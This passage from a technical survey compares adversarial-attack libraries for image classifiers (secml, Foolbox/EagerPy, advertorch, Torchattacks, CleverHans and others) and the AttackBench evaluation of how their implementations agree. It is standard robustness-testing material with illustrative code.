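For neural networks, secml wraps the PyTorch model, and the wrapper's backward method gets gradients from PyTorch's automatic differentiation. A scaler written in secml can therefore preprocess the input to a PyTorch network, and the chain rule gives the gradient through both. The changelog lists bugs at this boundary between the two libraries. One release corrected gradients that were wrong when the wrapper converted the network's scores to probabilities. Another fixed a miscount of the input features when one network prepared the input for another.

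### Separating the problem from the solver

secml describes an attack as a constrained optimization problem:

minimize L(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ within the valid range

Here L is a loss that falls as the attacker gets closer to the goal. The loss, the model, the distance and the budget define the problem. How to search for δ is left to a separate object, the solver. In outline:

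```python
problem = Problem(model, loss, budget=L2(0.5), valid_range=(0, 1))

GradientSolver().minimize(problem, x)       # white-box
GradientFreeSolver().minimize(problem, x)   # black-box
```

Both solvers use the same problem definition. On the scaled model, the gradient solver gets the gradient (4, −0.5) in one call and moves mostly along a. The gradient-free solver has to test changes to a and b. Lowering a by 0.1 cuts the score by 0.4, while raising b by 0.1 cuts it by only 0.05, so after two trials this solver too would move mostly along a.

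Melis and colleagues presented this as an advantage over CleverHans. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2019) extended the claim to Foolbox and ART in a later version of the paper, also called *secml*. The claim is too strong for ART, whose gradient-estimating wrapper also turns a white-box attack into a black-box one without new attack code. ART does this by wrapping the model, whereas secml changes the search. secml's method is more flexible because a gradient-free solver doesn't have to estimate a gradient. Neither method helps much if the target returns only labels.

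Separating the solver also makes it easier to improve every attack's search at once. secml's standard solver is PGD. A faster variant, PGD-LS, computes a gradient and then searches along it for a good step length by repeated halving. Each trial needs only a prediction, so the solver computes fewer gradients. On the two-feature model, where the gradient never changes, one gradient would be enough.

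Mistakes in a solver spread in the same way. Before version 0.11.2, the PGD solver did not always return the best point it had found. PGD-LS went wrong when two components of the gradient tied for the largest value, as would happen at every step for a model with the score a − b. Rounding could also leave a point projected onto an L2 budget slightly outside it, so secml now projects to a radius smaller by 0.000001.

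Users can spot some of these faults, which a final success rate doesn't show, because secml records the loss and position at every step. It also records the number of predictions and gradients the attack has used. If the loss is still falling at the last step, the attack needed more steps. If it jumps up and down, the steps were probably too large. If it ends higher than an earlier value, the solver passed a better point on the way.

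The library also plots security evaluation curves, which show how accuracy falls as the budget grows. On the scaled two-feature model under L∞, the curve for the single input would drop from 1 to 0 at a budget of 1.8/4.5 = 0.4.

### A TensorFlow attack on a PyTorch model

Melis and colleagues demonstrated the library by trying to make ResNet-18, a PyTorch image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection, label a picture of a race car as a tiger. They ran three attacks of 50 steps each.

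The first attack was CleverHans's version of Carlini–Wagner, written in TensorFlow. Carlini–Wagner balances the size of the change against the model's scores Z:

minimize ‖δ‖² + c · max(highest other score − tiger's score, −κ)

The constant c, here 0.4, sets how much the scores count. The constant κ sets how far the tiger's score must lead before the attack stops pushing it up. Melis and colleagues set κ to a million, a lead that no ordinary network would reach, so the attack kept raising the tiger's score. The resulting change had an L2 length of 1.87. For an image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, that averages about 0.005 per value, little more than one brightness level out of 255.

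secml's own PGD had the same budget of 1.87. The remaining attack, a version of PGD, could change only the pixels of the car's licence plate, but by any amount. After all three attacks, the network was more confident in "tiger" than in "race car". secml's explanation tools, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a decision, highlighted the area around the licence plate in the last image.

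The picture shows that a TensorFlow attack can run against a PyTorch model when secml supplies the predictions and gradients, and that the user can follow the attack step by step alongside secml's own. One picture can't show which attack is stronger, and Melis and colleagues didn't offer it as such a test.

Collecting those records from another library's attacks took work. According to the changelog, early versions of the CleverHans wrapper reported the number of gradients instead of the number of predictions, and confused a request for class 0 with a request for no particular class. The developers added loss records attack by attack over several releases. Security evaluation curves for CleverHans attacks came later, and users have to specify which setting represents the budget.

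secml depends on other libraries for much of what it does:

| Task | Code that does it |
|---|---|
| Storing arrays | NumPy and SciPy, inside `CArray` |
| Training conventional classifiers | scikit-learn |
| Gradients of conventional classifiers | secml |
| Neural networks and their gradients | PyTorch |
| PGD, PGD-LS and poisoning attacks | secml |
| Other evasion attacks | CleverHans and Foolbox |

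These dependencies limit where secml can run. Its CleverHans option needs TensorFlow 1, which rules out Python 3.8 and later. Because secml's array type hides two libraries from users, its developers have to deal with changes in both. SciPy 1.4 broke the code that reshapes sparse arrays, and SciPy 1.5 sometimes returned values of a different number type. New releases of scikit-learn also forced repairs.

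### What SecML-Torch kept

The Cagliari researchers' newer library, SecML-Torch, drops secml's own array type. Its models take and return PyTorch tensors (*secmlt.models package*), and PyTorch's automatic differentiation replaces the hand-derived gradients. The documentation describes support only for PyTorch models, not for scikit-learn classifiers like those in secml. The package list of SecML-Torch (2024) has no explanation or plotting package either. Users who want plots can install TensorBoard, a separate program for tracking training runs.

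The modular attack survived. SecML-Torch's *secmlt.adv.evasion package* describes a fixed-budget attack that the user assembles from parts:

```python
attack = ModularEvasionAttackFixedEps(
    y_target=None, num_steps=100, step_size=0.01,
    loss_function=my_loss,
    optimizer_cls=torch.optim.Adam,
    manipulation_function=my_change,
    initializer=my_start,
    gradient_processing=my_rule)
```

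The manipulation function applies the change to the input, the initializer sets the starting point, and the gradient rule can, for example, keep only the signs. The solver can be any PyTorch optimizer, including Adam, which people normally use to train networks. Committing to one library means that SecML-Torch can use all of PyTorch's optimizers without implementing its own. But those optimizers all need gradients, so changing the solver can't turn a white-box attack into a black-box one, as it could in secml.

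Even in modular code, one part can fail to pass a setting to another. Release notes on Safety's *Secml-torch* page list a fix in version 1.2.2 for the modular attack, which did not pass the step size to the optimizer. A user could set the step size without it affecting the attack.

SecML-Torch also still wraps attacks from other libraries. It has its own implementations of PGD and two minimum-norm attacks, FMN and DDN. According to its front page, all other evasion attacks come from Foolbox or Adversarial Library, a collection of attacks written in PyTorch. By default, SecML-Torch uses its own code for FMN and DDN but Foolbox's version of PGD. The native attacks come with full step-by-step records, so a tester who wants those records for PGD has to request the native version by name.

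### EagerPy's shared tensor

SecML-Torch supports one learning library and uses it for the numerical work. *EagerPy* (Rauber, Bethge and Brendel, 2020) describes a way to do the same with several libraries, without the overhead of converting data to and from NumPy.

By 2020 the learning libraries had become similar enough to make another approach practical. Theano, MXNet and early versions of TensorFlow made the programmer describe the whole computation before running it. PyTorch ran each operation as soon as the program reached it, which is called eager execution, and TensorFlow 2 adopted the same style. The remaining differences were often in naming. For example, the function that adds up a tensor is `sum` in PyTorch and `reduce_sum` in TensorFlow, and the argument for the dimension to sum over is `dim` in PyTorch and `axis` in TensorFlow.

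EagerPy hides these differences behind an abstract `Tensor` class, with one subclass for each library. Every EagerPy tensor holds a reference to the original, or native, tensor in an attribute called `raw`. In outline, the `sum` method looks like this:

```python
class PyTorchTensor(Tensor):
    def sum(self, axis=None):
        return PyTorchTensor(torch.sum(self.raw, dim=axis))

class TensorFlowTensor(Tensor):
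    def sum(self, axis=None):
        return TensorFlowTensor(tf.reduce_sum(self.raw, axis=axis))
```

Code that uses only such methods works with any of the four libraries. Rauber and colleagues use the L2 norm as an example. Slightly rewritten, their function is:

```python
import eagerpy as ep

def norm(values):
    t = ep.astensor(values)
    squares = t.square()
    length = squares.sum().sqrt()
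    return length.raw
```

If a user calls `norm` with a PyTorch tensor holding 3 and 4, `astensor` puts it inside a `PyTorchTensor` without copying the numbers. PyTorch squares them to get 9 and 16, adds the squares to get 25, and takes the square root to get 5. The last line removes the EagerPy wrapper and returns an ordinary PyTorch tensor. If the original tensor is on the GPU, every step runs there. A TensorFlow user calls the same function and gets a TensorFlow tensor back.

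Because PyTorch carries out every operation itself, outside code can also differentiate through the function and get the gradient (0.6, 0.8).

### Making differentiation work the same way

Translating `sum` takes one line per library, but Rauber and colleagues found automatic differentiation the hardest part to unify, because the libraries differ in what a programmer differentiates. In PyTorch, the programmer marks a tensor, computes a loss, calls `backward` on the loss and reads the gradient from the marked tensor. In TensorFlow, the programmer opens a recorder called a gradient tape, computes the loss while the tape is recording and then gets the gradient from the tape. In JAX, the programmer passes in a function and gets back a new function that computes the gradient.

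EagerPy adopts JAX's style for all of them. The other direction would have been difficult, since JAX needs the function and can't recover a gradient from a loss the program has already computed. PyTorch and TensorFlow can easily work with a function, because EagerPy can run it for them at the right moment:

```python
# PyTorch
def value_and_grad(f, x):
    x = x.detach().clone().requires_grad_()
    loss = f(x)
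    loss.backward()
    return loss, x.grad

# TensorFlow
def value_and_grad(f, x):
    with tf.GradientTape() as tape:
        tape.watch(x)
        loss = f(x)
    return loss, tape.gradient(loss, x)

# JAX
def value_and_grad(f, x):
    return jax.value_and_grad(f)(x)
```

These are simplified versions without EagerPy's own tensor objects. With them, an attack's author writes the loss as a function and makes one call:

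```python
loss, grad = ep.value_and_grad(loss_fn, x)
x = x + eps * grad.sign()
```

For the original two-feature model at (0.5, 0.4), the call returns a loss of −0.6 and a gradient of (−2, 1) with PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. With ε = 0.3, the next line gives (0.2, 0.7), the same result as the four-line PyTorch program. EagerPy's arithmetic works on NumPy arrays, but this call does not, so EagerPy offers no gradients for scikit-learn models. secml's developers derived the gradients for those models by hand.

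Functions with the same name can return different results in different libraries. By default, NumPy's standard deviation divides by the number of values, n, while PyTorch's divides by n − 1. For the numbers 1 and 3, NumPy returns 1 and PyTorch returns about 1.41. A layer that only translated function names would return either result without an error, and the same attack would behave differently depending on the model's library.

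Rauber and colleagues guard against this with a large set of tests that compare the subclasses with each other. Every proposed change must pass these tests before it enters the library. The tests also serve as the definitive list of supported operations and settings. They affect small decisions, such as how to handle a request to remove a dimension of length 1 when the dimension is actually longer. NumPy raises an error, while PyTorch silently leaves the tensor unchanged. EagerPy adopted the error in version 0.27.0, according to release notes on Safety.

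Such tests show that the building blocks agree across libraries. An attack built from them can still contain a mistake, which will then be the same in every library.

### Foolbox Native

EagerPy's main user is Foolbox, whose developers rewrote it from scratch on the new layer in 2020. They call the result Foolbox 3 or Foolbox Native. It still has model wrappers, but these no longer convert anything to NumPy. According to the package page by Rauber and colleagues, a PyTorch user runs an attack like this:

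```python
fmodel = fb.PyTorchModel(model, bounds=(0, 1))
attack = fb.attacks.LinfPGD()
raw, clipped, success = attack(
    fmodel, images, labels, epsilons=[0.0, 0.1, 0.3])
```

A TensorFlow user changes only the wrapper. Foolbox Native therefore keeps the main advantage of the original Foolbox, that one implementation of an attack works with several learning libraries.

The user now passes a list of perturbation budgets, and the attack reports success or failure at each. The smallest successful change for the two-feature model is 0.2, so a strong enough attack fails at budgets of 0 and 0.1 and succeeds at 0.3. A budget of zero is a useful check because the only possible successes are inputs the model already gets wrong.

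The rewrite also added proper support for batches, in which the attack changes many inputs at once. `value_and_grad` needs a single number to differentiate, so the attack can add up the losses of all the images. As long as the model treats each image separately, changing one image affects only its own loss, and the gradient of the sum contains the correct gradient for every image. The attack then needs only one backward pass for the whole batch instead of one per image.

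### What a translation layer can't hide

EagerPy offers only the operations that someone has translated. `sort` arrived in version 0.26.0, and `topk`, which finds the k largest values, only in 0.30.0, the latest release. Before 0.30.0, someone writing an attack that changes the ten most influential pixels had to sort all the pixels and take the top ten, which is more computation than necessary, or call PyTorch directly through `raw`. Rauber and colleagues designed EagerPy to allow such mixing, but a function that calls PyTorch directly works only with PyTorch. Its author has to write TensorFlow and JAX versions too or leave those frameworks unsupported.

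Eager execution is a deeper assumption. Rauber and colleagues acknowledge that a library can run faster when the whole computation is specified in advance, and both TensorFlow and JAX let users compile functions for this reason. JAX's compiler runs the function once with placeholders instead of numbers. Many attacks contain a line such as "stop if every image is now misclassified", which can't be evaluated on placeholders. The attack's author has to rewrite the loop in a form the compiler accepts, since a layer built around ordinary Python loops doesn't do this automatically. Version 0.30.0 included small changes to support compilation in TensorFlow, so the layer can work with compilation at least in part.

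A translation layer also has to be updated as the libraries beneath it change. The same release restored EagerPy's ability to recognize a JAX array. Without it, `astensor` can't choose a subclass for the array, and no translated code can run on it. piwheels' *eagerpy* page dates the release to 8 August 2021 and lists no later one. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, dates the last change to EagerPy's repository to March 2023. Foolbox has remained more active, with a change in December 2025 according to Ecosyste.ms' *JOSS* page.

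Code that hasn't been updated recently may still work, since operations like `sum` and `sqrt` rarely change. Foolbox's developers say they expect newer versions of the learning libraries to work in general. But for Foolbox 3.3.4 they list only PyTorch 1.10.1, TensorFlow 2.6.3 and an early release of JAX as tested, so a user whose model runs on a current version depends on translations that aren't listed as tested with that version.

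## Writing for one learning library at a time

An attack library that supports only PyTorch doesn't need to convert data to NumPy or go through a translation layer. Its attacks call PyTorch directly, so the code can be short, PyTorch users can read it without learning another set of array operations, and the data stays on the GPU. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) gives concise code and speed as reasons for this design. Speed matters especially in adversarial training. If every training step begins with ten steps of PGD, the network runs forward and backward ten extra times, and any overhead in the attack is repeated each time.

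Native code can also stay differentiable from start to finish. For the two-feature model, a few lines of PyTorch return the derivative with respect to the step size α that a NumPy attack can't provide:

```python
alpha = torch.tensor(0.1, requires_grad=True)
x = torch.tensor([0.5, 0.4], requires_grad=True)
for _ in range(2):
    grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss(x), x)
    x = x + alpha * grad.sign()
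loss(x).backward()
print(alpha.grad)      # 6
```

This matches the derivative worked out by hand earlier. An attack that calls `detach` at every step gives it up.

All this helps only people whose models run in the chosen library. In deep-learning research, most do. In 2023, about 80% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that named a learning library used PyTorch, according to *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025). JetBrains' *PyTorch vs. TensorFlow* (2026) puts PyTorch's share at 85% of deep-learning papers at top conferences. Neither figure is specific to research on attacks, but PyTorch is also the more widely supported of the two among attack libraries. All seven that Catal and Günther compared in *AdvSecureNet* (2024), including their own, supported PyTorch, while four supported TensorFlow. The supply of models to test is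 also shifting toward PyTorch. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) announced that Transformers, a widely used library of model definitions, would drop support for TensorFlow and for Flax, a neural-network library built on JAX, and keep only PyTorch.

The claim is weaker outside research. JetBrains puts TensorFlow's market share at 37% and PyTorch's at 25%. A company with an older TensorFlow model can't run a PyTorch attack on it without converting or wrapping it.

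### One search routine for many targets

advertorch shows how much a library can do within PyTorch. Ding and colleagues build each gradient-based attack from three parts:

- `predict`, a function that takes the input and returns some output
- `loss_fn`, which compares that output with a target y
- `perturb`, which searches for the change to the input

The search only ever computes `loss_fn(predict(x), y)` and its gradient. It needs no information about what the output means. In outline, an L∞ version looks like this:

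```python
def perturb(predict, loss_fn, x, y, eps, step, n):
    x_adv = x.clone()
    for _ in range(n):
        x_adv = x_adv.detach().requires_grad_(True)
        loss = loss_fn(predict(x_adv), y)
        grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x_adv)
        x_adv = x_adv + step * grad.sign()
        x_adv = x + (x_adv - x).clamp(-eps, eps)
        x_adv = x_adv.clamp(0, 1)
    return x_adv.detach()
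```

For an ordinary attack on a classifier, `predict` is the network, y is the correct label and the loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For an attack on the network's internal features, `predict` stops at an inner layer. The target is then what that layer computes for some other image, called the guide:

```python
# make the label wrong
perturb(model, F.cross_entropy, x, labels, eps, step, n)

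# imitate the guide image inside the network
target = inner(guide_image).detach()
closeness = lambda out, y: -F.mse_loss(out, y)
perturb(inner, closeness, x, target, eps, step, n)
```

The minus sign is needed because `perturb` raises the loss, while this attack has to reduce the distance between the two sets of features. In advertorch, the two attacks are called `LinfPGDAttack` and `FastFeatureAttack`, and both use the same search function.

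Suppose the two-feature model has an inner layer that computes the sum a + b and the difference a − b. The score is still 2a − b, now computed as 0.5(a + b) + 1.5(a − b). The input (0.5, 0.4) has the inner values 0.9 and 0.1. The guide is the input (0.3, 0.2), which has the inner values 0.5 and 0.1.

The attack on the label lowers a and raises b. The attack on the features lowers both, because it has to reduce the sum by 0.4 without changing the difference. After two steps of 0.1 it reaches (0.3, 0.2), where the inner values match the guide's exactly. The score there is 0.4, so the label hasn't changed. A test that counted only wrong labels would record a failure, even though the attack succeeded in matching the features. These attacks matter for systems that use the features directly, such as face recognition that compares a stored set of features with a new one.

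A single attack can also combine the two goals. Ding and colleagues give the example of one change to an input that makes model A misclassify it and makes its internal representation in model B resemble a guide's. `predict` then returns a pair of outputs, `y` becomes a pair of targets, and the loss is the sum of two terms, while `perturb` stays the same. The user has to weight the terms, because a large loss from one model can outweigh the other.

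ART needed new wrapper methods for custom losses and inner layers. CleverHans 2.1.0 has a separate class for the feature attack, with its own setting for the layer (Papernot and colleagues). In advertorch, any differentiable PyTorch function can serve as `predict`. Another PyTorch package, robustness, uses its input-changing code for attacks and also to reconstruct images from their internal features and produce pictures of what a feature responds to.

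Some attacks don't fit this pattern, so advertorch implements its single-pixel attack, its local search and the Jacobian Saliency Map Attack separately. The saliency map attack needs a derivative for every class, but the shared routine computes the gradient of only one loss.

The library's defences are also ordinary PyTorch modules. A user can put a JPEG filter in front of a network and pass the pair to an attack as its `predict` argument. If the filter has no useful gradient, a wrapper supplies a substitute. Ding and colleagues judged that training methods varied too much to turn into modules, so they provided adversarial training as an example script that users can copy and change.

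### Conventions in place of settings

An attack can be simpler to call if the library fixes in advance what every model looks like. Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, requires images with values from 0 to 1 and a model that returns one row of class scores per image. With those two rules, the user needs two lines:

```python
atk = torchattacks.PGD(model, eps=8/255, alpha=2/255, steps=4)
adv_images = atk(images, labels)
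```

Torchattacks' package page, *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch*, also shows how to run an ART attack from inside Torchattacks. The code has to give ART's wrapper the input's valid range and shape, the number of classes, a loss and an optimizer, even though the optimizer is for training and the attack doesn't train the model.

The shorter call works because most image classifiers in torchvision, PyTorch's own collection of vision models, return their scores in the form that Torchattacks needs. Other models may return several outputs or put their scores in a dictionary. One user asked how to attack a model of the second kind, in a question that appears in Ecosyste.ms' *Harry24k/adversarial-attacks-pytorch issues and pull requests*. The remedy is a small module that picks out the scores:

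```python
class ScoresOnly(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, model):
        super().__init__()
        self.model = model
    def forward(self, x):
        return self.model(x)["logits"]
```

This is a wrapper like those in ART, except that the user writes it, and only for the unusual models.

A model that returns a dictionary causes an error, but one that returns probabilities instead of raw scores has the right output shape, so the attack still runs. Adversarial Library (AdvLib) requires raw scores partly because cross-entropy in PyTorch converts scores to probabilities itself. If the model has already done so, the conversion happens twice. For two classes, a model that is certain of its answer returns 1 and 0, and the second conversion turns these into about 0.73 and 0.27, so the loss no longer reflects how confident the model was.

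AdvLib's developers write most attacks as plain functions rather than classes. A call to one of its minimum-norm attacks is `ddn(model=model, inputs=inputs, labels=labels, steps=300)`. A reader can follow the search in one function without tracing methods through a hierarchy of classes. Because all the classification attacks take the same main arguments, other software can handle them with the same code. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_base* has a single generic wrapper that takes the attack function as an argument. Shared arguments can therefore provide some of the uniformity of a common base class.

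The library also attacks segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. These attacks need a mask to exclude pixels that have no correct label. By default, an attack counts as successful when it has changed the result for 99% of the remaining pixels. This default spares the user from choosing a threshold, but the success rate depends on that threshold. An attack that changes the result for 98% of those pixels in every image has a success rate of zero.

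*DeepRobust* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) is a PyTorch library for images and graphs. Its base class for image attacks includes a method that converts inputs to a common data type, which prevents a frequent kind of error. The library supplies networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and keeps default settings in a separate folder, so a beginner can run an attack without choosing any. Those settings may not suit another dataset. For example, a perturbation budget of 0.3, common for MNIST's black-and-white digits, is almost ten times the usual 8/255 for colour images.

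Catal and Günther moved the settings out of the code altogether. A user of AdvSecureNet can write them in a YAML file, a plain-text format for settings, and start the attack from the command line:

```text
advsecurenet attack -c ./fgsm.yml
```

A colleague can rerun the experiment from the same file without reading a script, but getting the same result also requires the same model weights and the same versions of AdvSecureNet and PyTorch.

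AdvSecureNet can also split an attack's images among several GPUs, and using seven roughly halved the time for a 20-step PGD attack. This works because the change to one image normally doesn't depend on the others. An attack that designs one change for many images, such as ART's Adversarial Patch, would need more communication between GPUs, because each would compute only part of the gradient for the shared patch.

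### Raw pixels in a model trained on normalized ones

The range from 0 to 1 causes the most confusion. Image classifiers commonly train on normalized pixels:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The usual ImageNet means for red, green and blue are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. Albumentations, an image-processing library, uses the same values as defaults. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns a red value between 0 and 1 into one between about −2.12 and 2.25. The program that loads the data often does this instead of the network.

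Suppose a tester reads that an attack needs values from 0 to 1, removes the normalization from the loading program and passes the network to the attack. The shapes are right and the code runs, but the network still expects normalized values. It treats a raw red value of 0 as 0.485 and a raw 1 as 0.714, so its input is in effect a washed-out picture with no dark or bright areas.

For example, suppose the two-feature model's builders trained it on features normalized with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. To give the score 2a − b, the network has to compute 0.5·zₐ − 0.25·z_b + 0.5, where zₐ and z_b are the normalized values of a and b. The input (0.5, 0.4) becomes (0, −0.4) and still scores 0.6.

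| Input | Score with normalization | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4), the original | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| (0.2, 0.7), after an attack with ε = 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.425 |
| (0, 1), the worst input in the valid range | −1 | 0.25 |

The attack succeeds with normalization, but without it the score stays positive for every input in the valid range, so no attack can succeed at any budget and the model looks perfectly robust. Omitting normalization shrinks the effective budget, multiplying it by the standard deviation. A change of 0.3 in the raw input reaches the network as 0.3 instead of 1.2. For an ImageNet network, a budget of eight brightness levels would have the effect of about 1.8 levels.

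Missing normalization can also inflate an attack's success rate. A network given washed-out pictures makes more mistakes before any attack begins, and a carelessly calculated success rate counts those mistakes as successes. A tester can catch the problem by measuring accuracy on unaltered inputs, using exactly the model and data that the attack receives. For the two-feature model, testing inputs that should have a negative score would reveal the problem at once, because without normalization the model gets all of them wrong.

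Kim recommends making normalization the model's first layer:

```python
class Normalize(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, mean, std):
        super().__init__()
        self.register_buffer("mean", torch.tensor(mean).view(1, 3, 1, 1))
        self.register_buffer("std", torch.tensor(std).view(1, 3, 1, 1))
    def forward(self, x):
        return (x - self.mean) / self.std

target = torch.nn.Sequential(Normalize(mean, std), model)
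```

The attack now works in pixel units, and ε keeps its ordinary meaning. PyTorch also applies the chain rule through the new layer, a step that ART's developers had to write into their wrapper by hand.

The opposite mistake is to pass normalized images to an attack that clips its results to the range from 0 to 1. With the usual MNIST mean of 0.13 and standard deviation of 0.31, the black background becomes −0.42. The clip raises it to 0, which represents dark grey in a normalized image. Every background pixel therefore changes by 0.42, even if ε is zero.

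Later versions of Torchattacks accept normalized images. Users declare the mean and standard deviation with `set_normalization_used`, and the attack converts the images back to pixel values before it starts. In *set_normalization_used* (talrub, 2024), a user training on MNIST asked why the attack couldn't work on the same normalized data as the training. A contributor replied that the attacks' internal code is built for values from 0 to 1. The user still didn't see why, since MNIST's pixels lie in that range before normalization, but the values need to be in that range when the attack clips them.

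A user can follow a rule about input ranges without knowing what happens inside a model. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Pre-trained googlenet performance dropped when the input image was normalized*, a user was training a program to generate perturbations against GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and got worse results with normalized images than with raw ones. The user suspected that the pretrained model rescaled its own input, but had compared only how often the perturbations fooled it. Measuring the model's ordinary accuracy on both kinds of input, which the user had not done, would have been a better test.

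### CleverHans from one library to three

CleverHans began as a TensorFlow library with a narrower purpose than ART or secml. Its developers wanted reference implementations of attacks, so that two papers reporting accuracy under FGSM would be using the same version of FGSM. Papernot and colleagues asked researchers to report the library's version, the attack and every setting. They treated any bug fix that changed a benchmark result as a change to the interface, which required a new major version number, so results were comparable only within one major version. The library left data preparation to its users, so two papers could follow all these rules and still normalize their images differently.

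Early CleverHans was closely tied to TensorFlow's original style of describing a computation before running it. An attack's `generate` method returned a symbolic tensor, a description of the altered input that TensorFlow would evaluate on demand. This made adversarial training simple. The user passed the tensor to the training function, which averaged the losses on the original and altered inputs, and the attack became part of the training computation. The library also had a small `Model` class that let it accept networks from Keras as well as plain TensorFlow code.

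That style became a burden when researchers moved to PyTorch and TensorFlow adopted eager execution. CleverHans version 3 added partial PyTorch support, a plotting module, a dataset module and a collection of models, according to release notes on Safety CLI. For the next version, the developers planned to return to the library's "initial principle" of reference implementations and support three learning libraries.

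Version 4.0 of CleverHans supports JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2, and keeps its TensorFlow 1 code in a separate folder. Each learning library has its own subdirectory for attacks, tutorials and defences, and the attacks don't share a translation layer (CleverHans). Foolbox covers the same three libraries with one code base.

CleverHans's choice leads to duplicated code. For FGSM, this means writing only a few lines three times. Carlini–Wagner takes more work, because the attack rewrites the problem so that every candidate stays in the valid range, runs the Adam optimizer on it and repeats the search for different values of the constant c. Duplication can also make bugs more work to fix. A release that followed version 3.0.0 fixed a bug in PGD's ε setting and another in the stopping rule of SPSA, a gradient-free attack. If all three versions of an attack contain the same bug, someone now has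 to fix it in each version.

Coverage can also become uneven. CleverHans's developers prioritize new PyTorch attacks and invite contributions for the other two libraries, so a JAX user may have to wait for an attack or write it themselves.

In return, each version can use its own library's normal style. A PyTorch researcher who wants to check an attack against the original paper can read it in PyTorch code, then copy that code into a project and change it without installing anything else. This is a good reason to accept some repetition in reference implementations, whose purpose is to show exactly what an attack does.

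Research code written for a single library still has to fit with other people's code. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 35 published defences, tried to combine them in one testing pipeline, and brought in 11 of them. The defences made different assumptions about datasets, network designs, software dependencies, and input and output formats, so a common learning library would have removed only some of the obstacles.

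Duplicated code does make some mistakes easier to find. Programmers who write an attack separately for each learning library may make different mistakes, which show up when someone runs the versions on the same model and compares the results. With a translation layer, a mistake in the attack is the same for every library, so this comparison wouldn't reveal it.

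## Do two libraries' versions of the same attack agree?

Attack libraries can make results comparable only if each library's version of an attack does what the published attack does. Cinà and colleagues tested this in AttackBench by running 20 gradient-based attacks, using the versions available in six libraries (AdvLib, ART, CleverHans, DeepRobust, Foolbox and Torchattacks) and in the original authors' code. This gave 102 implementations, counting an attack once for each distance it supports.

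The targets were nine image classifiers. Five classify CIFAR-10 images. One of these has no defence, and the rest have different defences, including adversarial training and a design that hides useful gradients. The other four classify ImageNet images, and three of them were adversarially trained. The tests used all of CIFAR-10's test images and 5,000 from ImageNet. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but its counts for the two datasets (510 and 140) add up to 650.

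Each implementation kept its default settings, except Carlini–Wagner, whose default number of steps was too large for the test. An attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. All nine models ran in PyTorch, so the comparison can't show whether one library's attack gives the same result on PyTorch and JAX models.

### How AttackBench counts and scores

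AttackBench counts passes by putting the model inside a wrapper, which leaves the attack's code untouched. In outline, for a single image:

```python
class CountingModel(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        if self.passes >= self.limit:
            return self.correct_scores + 0 * x.sum()
        self.passes += 1
        scores = self.model(x)
        self.keep_if_closest_error(x, scores)
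        return scores
```

Similar code counts the backward passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, it receives a gradient of zero and scores that favour the correct label, so it can continue without crashing but can't improve its result.

AttackBench's wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example the attack reaches at any step, which corrects for implementations that return the point from their last step even if an earlier one was better. A user who calls such an implementation directly may therefore get a worse result than its score suggests.

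Fixed-budget attacks need a search to find the smallest budget that works. AttackBench starts at a small budget, such as 1/255 under L∞, doubles it after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has one budget that fails and one that works, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between them. The search's ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each run gets about 100 gradient steps.

The score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any of the attacks found:

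optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and A is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. A* is the same area for a hypothetical best attack, which uses the smallest change that any implementation found for each image. Both areas are measured over budgets from zero to ε₀, where the best attack fools the model on every image. An attack that matches the best one everywhere scores 100%, and one that never causes an error scores zero. The overall score is the average over the models for one dataset.

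Suppose the model classifies three images correctly and the smallest known changes are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4. Then ε₀ is 0.4 and A* is 0.217. An attack that needs changes of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 has an area of 0.267, so its score is 0.133/0.183, or 73%.

The hardest image has a large effect on the scale. If the third image needed a change of 4 and the attack made one of 6, the score would be 98%, although the attack's changes would be 1.5 to 2 times as large as the best ones. A high score is therefore possible even when the attack does worse than the best on typical images.

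### Agreement varies by attack and distance

The table shows scores, as percentages, on the CIFAR-10 model without a defence. Every version fooled the model on at least 99.5% of the images, so the scores differ because some versions found smaller changes than others. FMN is a minimum-norm attack, and APGD is an automatic version of PGD.

| Attack | Original code | AdvLib | Foolbox | ART | Torchattacks | CleverHans |
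|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ | | | 56.2 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| PGD, L∞ | | 96.9 | 95.4 | 77.4 | 88.6 | |
| PGD, L2 | | 78.5 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 93.9 | |
| FMN, L∞ | 97.0 | 96.9 | 97.0 | | | |
| FMN, L2 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 66.2 | | | |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | | 96.0 | 95.8 | 84.8 | 65.3 | 95.5 |
| APGD, L∞ | 99.0 | 97.9 | | 93.2 | | |
| APGD, L2 | 97.9 | 96.8 | | 95.8 | | |

FGSM, which takes a single step and has almost nothing to configure, gets the same score in every library. More complex attacks often score differently, and the ranking of the libraries depends on the distance used. AdvLib's PGD is the best under L∞ and the worst under L2, while ART's is the worst under L∞ and the best under L2. Foolbox's FMN matches the original implementation under L∞ but scores 31 points lower under L2. Testers therefore can't assume that a library's attack that works well under one distance will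 work as well under another.

Cinà and colleagues found that the highest-ranked implementations mostly came from AdvLib, Foolbox or the original authors. As PGD shows, this pattern doesn't reliably predict which implementation of a particular attack is best. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and most rescaled the gradient before each step so that its size didn't determine how far they moved.

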